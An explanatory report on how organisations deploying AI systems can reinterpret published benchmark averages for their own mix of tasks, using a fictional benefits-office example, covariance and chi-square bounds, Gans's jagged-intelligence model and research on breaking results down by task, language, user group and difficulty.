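# How deployers who know little about their own conditions can use published AI evaluation results

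## What does an average evaluation score tell a deployer, and what does it leave out?

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports the result. The companies that build AI systems publish results when they release a new model, and government institutes, universities and independent testers publish their own. Some readers are organisations, such as hospitals or city councils, that have to pick a system for a particular job. They often find a single percentage for each system, which the evaluator calculated without knowing anything about the organisation's work.

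A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is the person or organisation that uses it. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. One body can be both, such as a council that builds and runs its own chatbot. A deployer that buys its system has to rely on tests that other people designed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST inviting comments on draft testing guidance, includes such deployers among the users of evaluation reports, mentioning business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators. It also acknowledges that automated benchmarks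 "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

A benchmark is a test set with a scoring rule, which researchers take to represent some task or ability and use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 critical studies, gives roughly this definition and adds that the scoring rule usually produces a single number. When that number averages the results over all items, it is an aggregate score. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions themselves. People quote the score because they expect it to hold for other questions, and its usefulness to a deployer depends on which questions those are.

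### The score as a weighted average

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' requests. It is choosing between two candidates, X and Y, and has published results for both on the same 1,000-item test. The example and all its figures are fictional.

| Stratum | Items of this kind | Number of items | Test mix (p) | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple questions in English | 600 | 60% | 95% | 88% |
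| B | Forms and calculations | 200 | 20% | 90% | 86% |
| C | Requests in other languages | 150 | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| D | Multi-step cases with missing facts | 50 | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| All | | 1,000 | 100% | 87.5% | 85.8% |

Each of the four rows is a stratum, a group of test items that share a stated condition. The shares of the strata in the test make up the test mix, p. If a(s) is the accuracy in stratum s, the aggregate score is

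published score = Σ p(s) × a(s)

where Σ means "add up over all strata". For X that is 0.60 × 95 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5.

Simple questions in English contribute 57 of those 87.5 points, and multi-step cases contribute 2. If X had failed every item in D, its average would still have been 85.5%, and if it had solved them all, 90.5%. A reader who has only the average therefore learns almost nothing about multi-step cases, where the two assistants are 30 points apart. X leads by 17 items overall. It gets 42 more right than Y in A and 8 more in B, but 18 fewer in C and 15 fewer in D.

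The office needs the same sum with different weights. Its own shares of the four kinds of request are the local mix, q, and the accuracy it can expect is

local accuracy = Σ q(s) × a(s)

If C and D make up enough of its requests, Y is the better choice despite the lower score. The formula assumes that a(s) stays the same as in the test, but accuracy within a stratum can also shift when the requests come from real claimants.

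The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes this sum as a correction to published benchmarks, with weights taken from usage logs or other data on how often people send each kind of prompt. He sees the deployer's difficulty as a lack of information, because users care how reliable a system is on their own task but can usually see only a global signal of quality. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make the same comparison using difficulty instead of task type. A benchmark average weights every question equally, so the mix of easy and hard questions in the benchmark determines how much each level of difficulty counts, whatever the mix in the intended application. They estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest.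 In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range to match the even spread. This shows that the implicit weights are often lopsided, which a reader can't tell from the average. It doesn't measure how poorly the benchmarks suit any particular deployer, whose tasks won't be evenly spread either.

Evaluators do not necessarily choose a mix of test queries that matches anyone's workload. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), a study of how software finds the right "skill" for an AI agent, pools 411 queries of one type with 774 of another and 50 of a third. If every query counts equally, the largest group accounts for about 63% of the weight in the pooled score. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, the mix depends on what visitors ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee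 and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

The score also depends on the averaging rule. Some benchmarks average task by task, so a task with few items counts as much as a task with many. One of Gans's examples is BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tasks. If the evaluator of the fictional test weighted the four strata equally, the same answers would score 73.75% for X and 81.5% for Y.

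### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A published percentage can stand for either of two quantities, even before anyone considers a deployment. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. In the benefits example, benchmark accuracy covers only the 1,000 items, while generalized accuracy also covers items that the same test-writers might have written instead.

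Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy tend to be close, but their margins of error differ. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its score varies somewhat even on a fixed set of questions. The margin for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. It also discusses a common formula that divides the standard deviation of the results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

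The recipe gives each score in the fictional test a 95% margin of about two points on either side. X answered 17 more items correctly in this run, but whether it would lead on a new thousand items of the same kind is less certain. That depends partly on how often the two assistants fail on the same items, which the table does not show.

What the NIST authors add to these simple averages is the generalized linear mixed model. This is a regression in which each question has its own difficulty, and the statistician treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population. Sun and colleagues use a close relative for their difficulty estimates:

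probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to simulated data and to 22 frontier language models' results on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). When the mixed model was well specified, its estimate of generalized accuracy was much the same as the plain average, with a narrower margin of error. Mixed models require more assumptions about the data, though analysts can check some of them.

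For a deployer, the by-products may be more useful than the narrower margin. One is an estimate of how hard each question was for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An office that relies on its own sense of which requests are hard could easily be wrong.

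Mixed models also split the variation in results into variation between questions and variation within them. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid, on which a group of AI models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied more from question to question but less when the same question was repeated. The same average can therefore reflect errors concentrated on particular questions, which users might learn to recognise, or inconsistent errors on questions the model sometimes answers correctly.

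Neither benchmark accuracy nor generalized accuracy measures accuracy in a particular deployment. Generalized accuracy covers a wider population of questions, but they are similar to those in the benchmark and come in the same proportions. Another thousand items of the benefits test would again contain about 600 simple questions in English. Adding more items or using a better statistical model narrows the margin around Σ p(s) × a(s), but the estimate still reflects the benchmark's mix of questions, even if the office's mix is different. The calculation also includes no information about the office's claimants or the software it will put around the assistant. Scholars at Princeton tested 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs. In comments on NIST's draft guidance, they call their findings preliminary but in line with field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and deployment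 outcomes for AI agents.

### Four levels of local knowledge

How well the office can estimate q from p depends on what it knows about its own requests. It may know nothing, know the rough share of each type of request, have unlabelled records of past requests, or have a few checked cases.

An office opening a new service may have no local knowledge, much like the "blind" user in Gans's model, who must decide in advance whether to rely on a tool without seeing where it is weak. For evaluators in this position, Sun and colleagues suggest weighting all levels of difficulty evenly by default. They prove that, when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ, even weighting is the only weighting under which the measured difference cannot fall below the average difference. The proof assumes a fixed average that is itself evenly weighted, and they do not claim that even weighting is best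 in general. The idea also transfers poorly to strata, because kinds of request have no natural scale from low to high, as difficulty does. If someone splits stratum A into questions about payment dates and questions about opening hours, equal weighting raises the share of simple English questions from a quarter to two fifths, although nothing about the office has changed.

Experienced staff can estimate rough shares from memory, such as that most people write in English or about how often a case has papers missing. These guesses can be good enough for some categories and dangerous for others. If ten percentage points of the office's requests belong in B rather than A, X's expected accuracy falls by half a point, but if they belong in D, it falls by 5.5 points. Staff time is therefore better spent estimating the share of D than distinguishing A from B.

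Unlabelled records are old emails, chat logs or call notes without a verified right answer. Someone can sort a sample of them into strata to estimate q, but the records contain no evidence on whether X or Y would have answered correctly. Sorting takes more effort for some conditions than for others. Software can count languages, but a caseworker may be needed to notice that a file lacks a fact the decision depends on. Records also cover only the channels that produced them, so an email archive leaves out everyone who telephoned.

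With a few checked cases, the office has compared an assistant's answers to real requests with the right ones, which gives it its first direct, though limited, evidence of local accuracy. If 17 of 20 answers are correct, the usual 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 62% to 97%, and the published averages of both assistants lie well inside it. Twenty cases cannot replace the thousand published items, but they could expose a gross failure, such as an assistant that gets most of the office's requests wrong. An office can also have checked cases without knowing its shares of easy and difficult requests, for example when a supervisor has tried a dozen difficult files but nobody has counted the easy ones.

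## How far can results in one deployment differ from the published average?

The difference can be large enough to change which system a deployer should choose. Suppose the benefits office sorts a sample of last year's requests and finds that 30% are simple questions in English, 20% are forms and calculations, 30% are requests in other languages and 20% are multi-step cases with missing facts. With these shares as weights, X's expected accuracy falls from 87.5% to 75.5% and Y's from 85.8% to 82.2%. X leads by 1.7 points on the published test but would trail by 6.7 points in this office, even if both assistants did exactly as well on each kind of request as they did in the test.

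A much smaller change in the mix would remove X's lead. In an office with shares of 54, 20, 18 and 8%, a fifth of the way from the test mix to the local one, the two assistants would perform almost equally well.

### The gap as a covariance

Dividing each local share by the corresponding test share shows where X's 12 points go. The result, q/p, is the weight each test item should carry for this office. Multi-step cases get a weight of 4 because they are four times as common in the office as in the test.

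| Stratum | Test mix (p) | Local mix (q) | Weight (q/p) | X's accuracy minus its 87.5% average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simple, English | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | +7.5 | −2.25 |
| B: forms | 20% | 20% | 1 | +2.5 | 0 |
| C: other languages | 15% | 30% | 2 | −17.5 | −2.63 |
| D: multi-step | 5% | 20% | 4 | −47.5 | −7.13 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | −12.0 |

Each contribution is the test share, times the weight minus 1, times X's deviation from its average. The contributions add up to the whole gap for a simple reason. Write w(s) for q(s)/p(s) and ā for the published score. Local accuracy is Σ q(s) × a(s), which equals Σ p(s) × w(s) × a(s). The weights average 1 over the test mix, because Σ p(s) × w(s) is just Σ q(s). Subtracting ā from every accuracy therefore leaves the difference between the two scores unchanged, and

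local accuracy − published score = Σ p(s) × [w(s) − 1] × [a(s) − ā]

The right-hand side is the covariance between accuracy and weight over the test mix. It is negative when the system tends to do badly on the conditions that are more common in the office than in the test, and positive when the system tends to do well on them. An office with 80% simple English questions and 20% forms would get 94% accuracy from X, 6.5 points above the published score.

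Local results can also match the published average even when the local mix of requests is very unlike the test mix. If 87.5% of an office's requests were forms and 12.5% were in other languages, X would get 87.5% right, the same as its published average.

### A limit on the gap

No covariance can be larger, in either direction, than the product of the two standard deviations, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Here one of them is the standard deviation of accuracy across strata, with each stratum counted by its test share. The other is the standard deviation of the weights, which equals the square root of the chi-square distance between the mixes:

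χ² = Σ [q(s) − p(s)]² / p(s)

So the gap cannot exceed the standard deviation of accuracy times √χ². For the office, χ² is 0.15 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.75, so √χ² is about 0.87. X's accuracies have a standard deviation of 13.92 points, so the limit is 12.05 points, and the actual gap is 12.0. Y's have a standard deviation of 4.19 points, so the limit is 3.63 points, and the actual gap is 3.6.

Both assistants come this close to the limit because their accuracy falls almost in a straight line as the weight rises from 0.5 to 4. That pattern depends on this office's mix, and with a different mix the gap can be far below the limit. For the office that handles mostly forms, χ² is 2.93 and X's limit is nearly 24 points, but X's actual gap is zero.

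Conditions that are rare in the test strongly affect the limit because the formula divides by p. Multi-step cases are only 5% of the test items, but they contribute 0.45 of the χ² of 0.75. If the office met a condition that the test left out, χ² would be infinite and the formula would give no useful limit.

The spread of accuracy depends on the system and on how finely someone divides the test. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure, the jaggedness index. It is the standard deviation of a system's scores across tasks, where each score is the number of standard deviations above or below human performance, with extreme values capped. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles,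 for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, which had improved most on the puzzles, had an index of 0.91. Two tests are far too few to characterise either system, and the paper leaves real estimates to future work. A deployer couldn't use the index in the limit above, because it measures scores relative to human performance and counts every task equally.

### Gans's model of a user who cannot see the weak spots

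The identity allows results in one deployment to be either better or worse than the published average. Gans argues that there is reason to expect worse results for users, and he tries to show why with his model of "artificial jagged intelligence".

He imagines every task a user might bring as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number. Along the line this number wanders at random, in what mathematicians call Brownian motion, so that the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. The AI system has the right answer at certain scattered places, its knowledge points. For a task that falls in the gap between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off a value. In a gap of length L, a task at distance d from one end has an expected squared error of

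d × (L − d) / L

This is zero at the knowledge points, L/4 in the middle of the gap and L/6 on average across it, so longer gaps mean larger errors.

A "blind" user doesn't know where the system's knowledge points are, so they have to decide once, for all tasks, whether to use it. Using the system brings a benefit of 1 minus error/T, and not using it brings 0. T is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. A blind user gains by adopting the system only if its average error on the tasks they will actually bring is below T.

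Gans uses the example of a bridge to explain why people can easily get that average wrong. The spans between its pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres, and long spans sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so their average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can accept an average of up to 6 metres, the bridge is safe for them by the engineer's figure, but they would be right to refuse to cross. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

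The same thing happens on the line of tasks. Gans places the knowledge points independently at random, with an average of λ per unit of length (a Poisson process). The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly placed task averages 2/λ. The user's average error is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. Blind adoption is worthwhile only if T is at least 1/(3λ).

Suppose an organisation relies on a benchmark that tests every gap equally, as the engineer did with the spans. It measures an error of 1/(6λ) and adopts the system whenever its tolerance T is above that. If T is between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ), workers who then rely on the system blindly are worse off on average, which Gans calls over-adoption. For any distribution of gap lengths, the upper end of this range is 1 + CV² times the lower end, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean.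 On the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the factor is 1.36 and the range runs from 5 to 6.8 metres.

Adding knowledge points reduces the errors but does not necessarily narrow the range in relative terms. With twice as many pylons in the same pattern, the spans are 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average is then 2.5 metres and the walker's is 3.4, still 1.36 times as much. Gans also notes that a provider working towards an evenly weighted benchmark has no particular reason to close the longest gaps, though closing them would help users most. Similarly, in the benefits example, if the provider raised X's accuracy on multi-step cases by 10 points, the published score would rise by only half a point, while the office's expected accuracy would rise by 2 points.

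The loss falls on people who rely on the system for everything. Gans shows that users can avoid some of it if they can recognise the system's weak areas or verify its answers easily enough.

### How much of the argument holds up

Gans's model is a worst case under the covariance identity. Each gap is a stratum. The benchmark weights all gaps equally, but users meet each gap in proportion to its length, and error is also proportional to length. Error and weight are therefore perfectly correlated, so the difference between the benchmark average and the average users experience reaches the limit. In the bridge example, the standard deviation is 3 metres for the spans and 0.6 for the weights. Multiplying them gives 1.8 metres, which is the full difference between the benchmark average of 5 metres and the users' average of 6.8.

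The doubling of error depends on the benchmark sampling gaps evenly. If an evaluator instead drew tasks at random from the whole line, as users do in the model, long gaps would supply more of the test items and the benchmark average would match users' experience. Gans recommends this correction, but he argues that many real benchmarks are closer to sampling gaps evenly, because GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites of language tasks, and BIG-bench average their results task by task.

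That is weak evidence for a bias in one direction. A task in BIG-bench is not a gap between knowledge points, and nobody has mapped the gaps of a real system. Averaging task by task may give hard areas too little weight for one deployer and too much for another. Gans himself regards BIG-bench as a probe of rare, difficult tasks and TruthfulQA as a test of one kind of failure, since its 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. An office with routine work could easily do better than either score suggests. The model also spreads users' tasks evenly along the line, whereas real requests cluster. If providers train their systems most thoroughly on common requests, users' tasks will fall near knowledge points more often than they do in the model.

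Some of these results hold without the Poisson assumption. Whatever the distribution of gap lengths, a randomly placed task is more likely to land in a long gap than a randomly chosen gap is to be long, and the factor 1 + CV² holds for gap length as long as the variance is finite. The factor is 1 for perfectly even spacing and 2 for Poisson gaps. It can grow without limit when a few enormous gaps take up most of the line. When tasks vary in several dimensions, gaps become regions, and users still land disproportionately in the large ones.

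The step from gap length to error is less robust. The average of L/6 assumes Brownian motion in one dimension, and Gans accepts that the factor may differ in higher dimensions. Without Brownian motion, an evenly weighted benchmark still understates users' error if error rises with the size of the gap, but CV alone doesn't determine by how much. The threshold of 1/(3λ) and the exact doubling are results for the Brownian case.

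Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the retitled version published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), puts the point more generally as an "exposure effect". An organisation loses more in use than the benchmark indicates if, and only if, its work is concentrated on the system's weakest tasks. "Concentrated" has to mean that these tasks are more common in its work than in the benchmark. In the benefits office, simple English questions are tied for most common and X handles them best, but X still loses 12 points there because multi-step cases are four times as common as in the test. Read this way, the exposure effect is the covariance identity with losses in place of accuracies. It does not assume a line of tasks or random knowledge points, and it does not determine whether a given deployer will do worse or better than the benchmark.

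A ranking can also reverse among users with the same mix of tasks, because errors harm some users more than others. In an extension of his model, Gans assumes that harm grows more than in proportion to the size of an error, and compares a provider with a lower average error to one with fewer extreme errors. Users who can tolerate mistakes do better with the first provider, and users whom mistakes harm more do better with the second.

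### How widely current systems' results vary

We can't determine from theory how large the gaps are in practice, because that depends on how unevenly current systems perform and how much the mix of cases in a test differs from the mix in real work.

Scores often differ by tens of percentage points between types of task. On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents in many professional fields, two frontier models scored roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. In *EmailBench* (2026), one agent passed 80.0% of the tasks involving email filters but only 3 of the 17 (18%) requiring it to coordinate several steps. Seventeen tasks give a very rough estimate, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is still only about 41%.

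Such differences don't always affect the choice between systems. In *NatureBench* (2026), coding agents try to match the published results of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Their success rate ranged from 60.0% in relational reasoning to 17.9% in biomedical modelling, and all ten agents did poorly in much the same fields. A biomedical laboratory can therefore expect a below-average success rate from any of them, but the pattern gives it little reason to choose a different one.

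Rankings change when systems have different weaknesses. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks of the kind that companies handle in customer-management software. Averaged over 16 models, success was 90.24% in onboarding and 56.35% in customer support. The best model on customer support, Muse Glimmer 30B, was 12th overall. It solved 85 of the 125 support tasks, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so its first place may be partly luck. The two lowest-ranked models both scored 64.32% overall, but GPT-4.1 Nano solved 81.05% of the retail tasks and 32.00% of the support tasks, while the other model's scores varied less between areas.

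Language can matter as much as the type of task. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with translations that medical experts had reviewed. On the multiple-choice and text-comparison tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it had almost the same average accuracy, 65.0% and 65.3%. But Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which have more digital resources, and Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. From these figures, a clinic working only in those three languages could expect about 47% from Qwen and 59% from Gemma. For the five proprietary models, which were also the five most accurate, the drop was 1.9 to 5.5 points.

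Some of the measured difference comes from the translations. When the HealMed researchers compared expert-reviewed questions with the original machine translations, scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu shifted by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points, up in some cases and down in others. But shifts of that size could not explain the larger drops. On the test in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), where guessing would give 50%, Gemma 4 31B reached 98.86% in the best-resourced languages, while the largest models of all six families scored between 60% and 69% in the least-resourced ones.

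An average can also understate the leading system's advantage. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash led by 6.0 points on the average of eight language sequences but by 15.0 on the low-resource ones, where it scored 79.4. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of five models when the evidence was in English (0.489 on a scale from 0 to 1) but lost the most in other languages (0.101 on average). Yet the same model was among the five steadiest in *HealMed*. A system that handles a language well on one task may therefore handle it less well on another.

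Some breakdowns show smaller differences. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matched its questions to occupations and averaged the scores of three models. The averages were 0.83 for the work of procurement clerks, 0.88 for economists and 0.93 for survey researchers. However, averaging can hide the weaknesses of individual models, and the questions covered only one or two of the roughly ten kinds of activity in each of these jobs. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of assistants on everyday computer tasks, weaker models varied more from one domain to another, which suggests that the spread narrows as systems improve, although even the best models still had weak domains.

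There is less evidence about how much test mixes differ from real work, but it suggests that they differ considerably. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted agent benchmark items by the work skills they require. The benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, and included very little interaction with other people. When the mixes differ that much, even a fairly steady system can fall well short of its published score. If the benefits office handled only multi-step cases, χ² would be 19, and Y, the steadier of its two assistants, would lose 15.8 points.

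## Which conditions should published results be broken down by?

An evaluator can break results down by task, language, length, type of user or anything else recorded about each item, but many of these breakdowns wouldn't help a deployer. In the covariance formula, a stratum contributes nothing to the gap if the system's accuracy there equals its average accuracy overall, or if the stratum is as common in the deployment as in the test, as forms and calculations are in the benefits office.

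### Four tests of a useful stratum

A condition deserves its own row in a published table if it passes four tests:

- Accuracy differs across it. For a choice between two systems, the lead of one over the other should differ too. X leads Y by 7 points on simple questions and 4 on forms, so merging those rows would hardly affect the office's choice.
- Deployers differ in it. If every office had the same share of multi-step cases, a provider could put that share into the test and publish one average.
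- A deployer can estimate its own share of it.
- The test holds enough items of each kind.

The number of items limits how finely anyone can divide a test. An accuracy a, measured on n independent items, has a standard error of √[a(1 − a)/n]. X's 40% on the 50 multi-step cases has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval from 26% to 55%. If the provider splits these cases into ten subjects, such as housing costs or disability, with five items each, the standard error for each subject at 40% accuracy is about 22 points. Two right answers out of five are consistent with a true accuracy between 5% and 85%.

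If the office's multi-step cases are spread evenly over the ten subjects, the split does no harm, because the office's estimate still averages all 50 items. Those items contribute 1.4 points (a fifth of 7) to the standard error of its expected accuracy. But an office whose multi-step cases all concern disability has the most reason to want the split, and it would have only five items from which to estimate accuracy on a fifth of its requests, which would raise the contribution to 4.4 points.

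Merging strata can also make an estimate less accurate. If the provider combined requests in other languages with multi-step cases, X would have 125 right answers out of 200, or 62.5%, with a standard error of only 3.4 points. But the test has three requests in other languages for every multi-step case, while the office has three for every two, so the merged figure would lead the office to expect 77.75% from X instead of 75.5%. Merging would barely reduce the standard error that these requests add to the office's estimate, from 1.8 points to 1.7, so it is better to keep the two rows apart.

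The number of test items behind each result falls fastest when a report combines several conditions. Four kinds of task, ten languages and three age groups make 120 combinations, so a test of 1,000 items has about eight for each. Deployers will often have to infer results for combinations that no report shows.

The main ways of dividing results differ most in how a deployer can find out its own share.

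| Results divided by | How a deployer can estimate its share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Staff sort a sample of past requests | One label can cover very different tasks |
| Language | Software counts languages in the records | Few items in less common languages |
| User group | Records or surveys, where people agree to this | Rare groups have few items, and labels can be wrong or intrusive |
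| Difficulty | Run many models on requests with known answers | The scale depends on those models |
| Abilities demanded | A language model rates a sample of past requests | Too many combinations for a simple table |

### Task type and language

Staff can usually sort requests by task type, but agreeing on a list of types is harder. Morris and colleagues compare three kinds of list. Lists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, typically have a manageable ten to twenty headings, but researchers have not yet established that models that score well on cognitive tests also do well at practical work. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but can be enormous. The US occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. A test of 1,000 items would have about four for each O*NET activity and one for every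 fourteen ESCO skills. The third kind lists the tasks that people actually give to AI systems. Morris and colleagues think this may suit policymakers, but such a list always lags behind changes in use. For an office sorting its own mail, a handful of broad practical headings is probably best.

Language easily passes the first three tests. Accuracy can fall by more than 20 points between languages, offices serve different populations, and software can do the counting. But splitting results by language can leave too few items in each. If the 150 items in other languages covered ten languages equally, X's 70% would have a standard error of about 12 points in each. One compromise is to pool languages in which systems have similar problems, as *HealMed* does with Thai, Swahili and Zulu. An office that serves only Zulu speakers must then assume that systems perform similarly in all three languages.

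### User groups and disaggregated evaluation

Researchers have reported face-recognition results separately by pose, lighting, race, gender and age since the early 2000s. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices involved in assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people.

An evaluator first has to decide whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. A confirmatory evaluation tests hypotheses stated beforehand. It needs enough data for each group, in roughly equal amounts, and must account for everything else that could affect the results. An exploratory evaluation can be looser because its purpose is to find differences worth investigating. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known examples as exploratory.

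The choice of groups affects what an evaluation can find. The Gender Shades study tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall, so separate tables for gender and skin tone would have understated the error rate for women with darker skin. Existing datasets included too few of these women for the study, 7.4% of one standard set of face images and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built their own set from photographs of members of six parliaments.

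Differences between groups can have other causes. NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that the gap might come from differences in the time between the photographs. An evaluator can deal with such factors by using data that resemble the real population, by holding the factor constant, or by testing a range of its values and reporting each. Realistic data are the easiest to obtain but can contain the same accidental correlations. Holding a factor constant can hide its effects. For example, testing only in good lighting would hide that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin. Testing a range of values gives the most conclusive results but requires the most data.

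The remaining choices are what to test, what to measure and who runs the evaluation. Testing a whole system in use reveals the errors people will encounter, and testing its components helps locate the cause. A system that controls entry to a workplace can wrongly admit strangers or wrongly refuse employees, so one accuracy figure is not enough. Outside evaluators may be more credible than the provider's own staff, but they can often see only the system's inputs and outputs.

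Reweighting results by user group is difficult because an office may have no record of its claimants' ethnicity or disability, and guessing from names or photographs is unreliable and ethically doubtful. There is still a reason to publish results by group, even when they would barely change a deployer's average. If X failed on every request from a group that sends 2% of an office's mail, nobody in that group would get a correct answer, but the office's accuracy would fall by two points at most.

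### Difficulty as a scale

Difficulty separates results more sharply than any subject label because it is defined by which models succeed. To estimate it, Sun and colleagues had 12 language models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, attempt each item up to 32 times. For benchmarks of AI agents, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. Their logistic model rates an item that only weak models fail as easier than one that strong models also fail. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so a benchmark can be described by how its items are distributed over that range.

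A deployer's requests would have a distribution of their own. Let W be the average distance that the benchmark's items would have to move along the line to match it, and let L be the fastest rate at which one model's lead over another changes with difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the deployer's mix| ≤ L × W

MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has a W of 0.164 from an even spread. If L is 50 points, meaning a lead can change by at most 50 points over the whole scale, then moving to an evenly spread workload could change the lead by at most 8.2 points. A model with a published lead of 10 points would still be ahead, but one with a lead of 5 might not. Readers can't calculate this limit from the two models' average scores, because L depends on how each model's results vary with difficulty.

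A benchmark can also have no items across part of the difficulty scale. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. Even HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, had a gap of 0.165. A model could improve a great deal within such a gap without any change in its score. Sun and colleagues used a language model to rewrite existing items at the missing levels of difficulty. Adding three of these items to each benchmark shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21–39% in the eight benchmarks they tried.

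This work is more useful to people who build tests than to a benefits office. The office would have to know the right answer to a request and run a range of models on it to place it on the scale. The request's position would also depend on which models the office ran. Each benchmark has its own scale, so a difficulty of 0.5 on one may not match 0.5 on another.

### Demand profiles

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this dependence by rating what each item requires. Of their 18 scales, 11 cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, one covers how unusual the task is, and one covers how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can meet a demand at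 level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4, although nobody has yet calibrated the scales against real populations. They also rate how hard each answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question is easier than the same question without options.

Written instructions describe every level and give three examples of each. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, use these instructions to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the ratings of five of the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. An item's ratings together make up its demand profile.

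Next, they ran 15 language models on the items and worked out an ability profile for each. For every scale and level, they kept only items on which no other demand was higher, so that failures would mostly reflect the demand in question. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and an average accuracy of 62% on the items for that scale. Zhou and colleagues point out that this accuracy would drop below 40% if someone repeated the level-5 items 500 times. The ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

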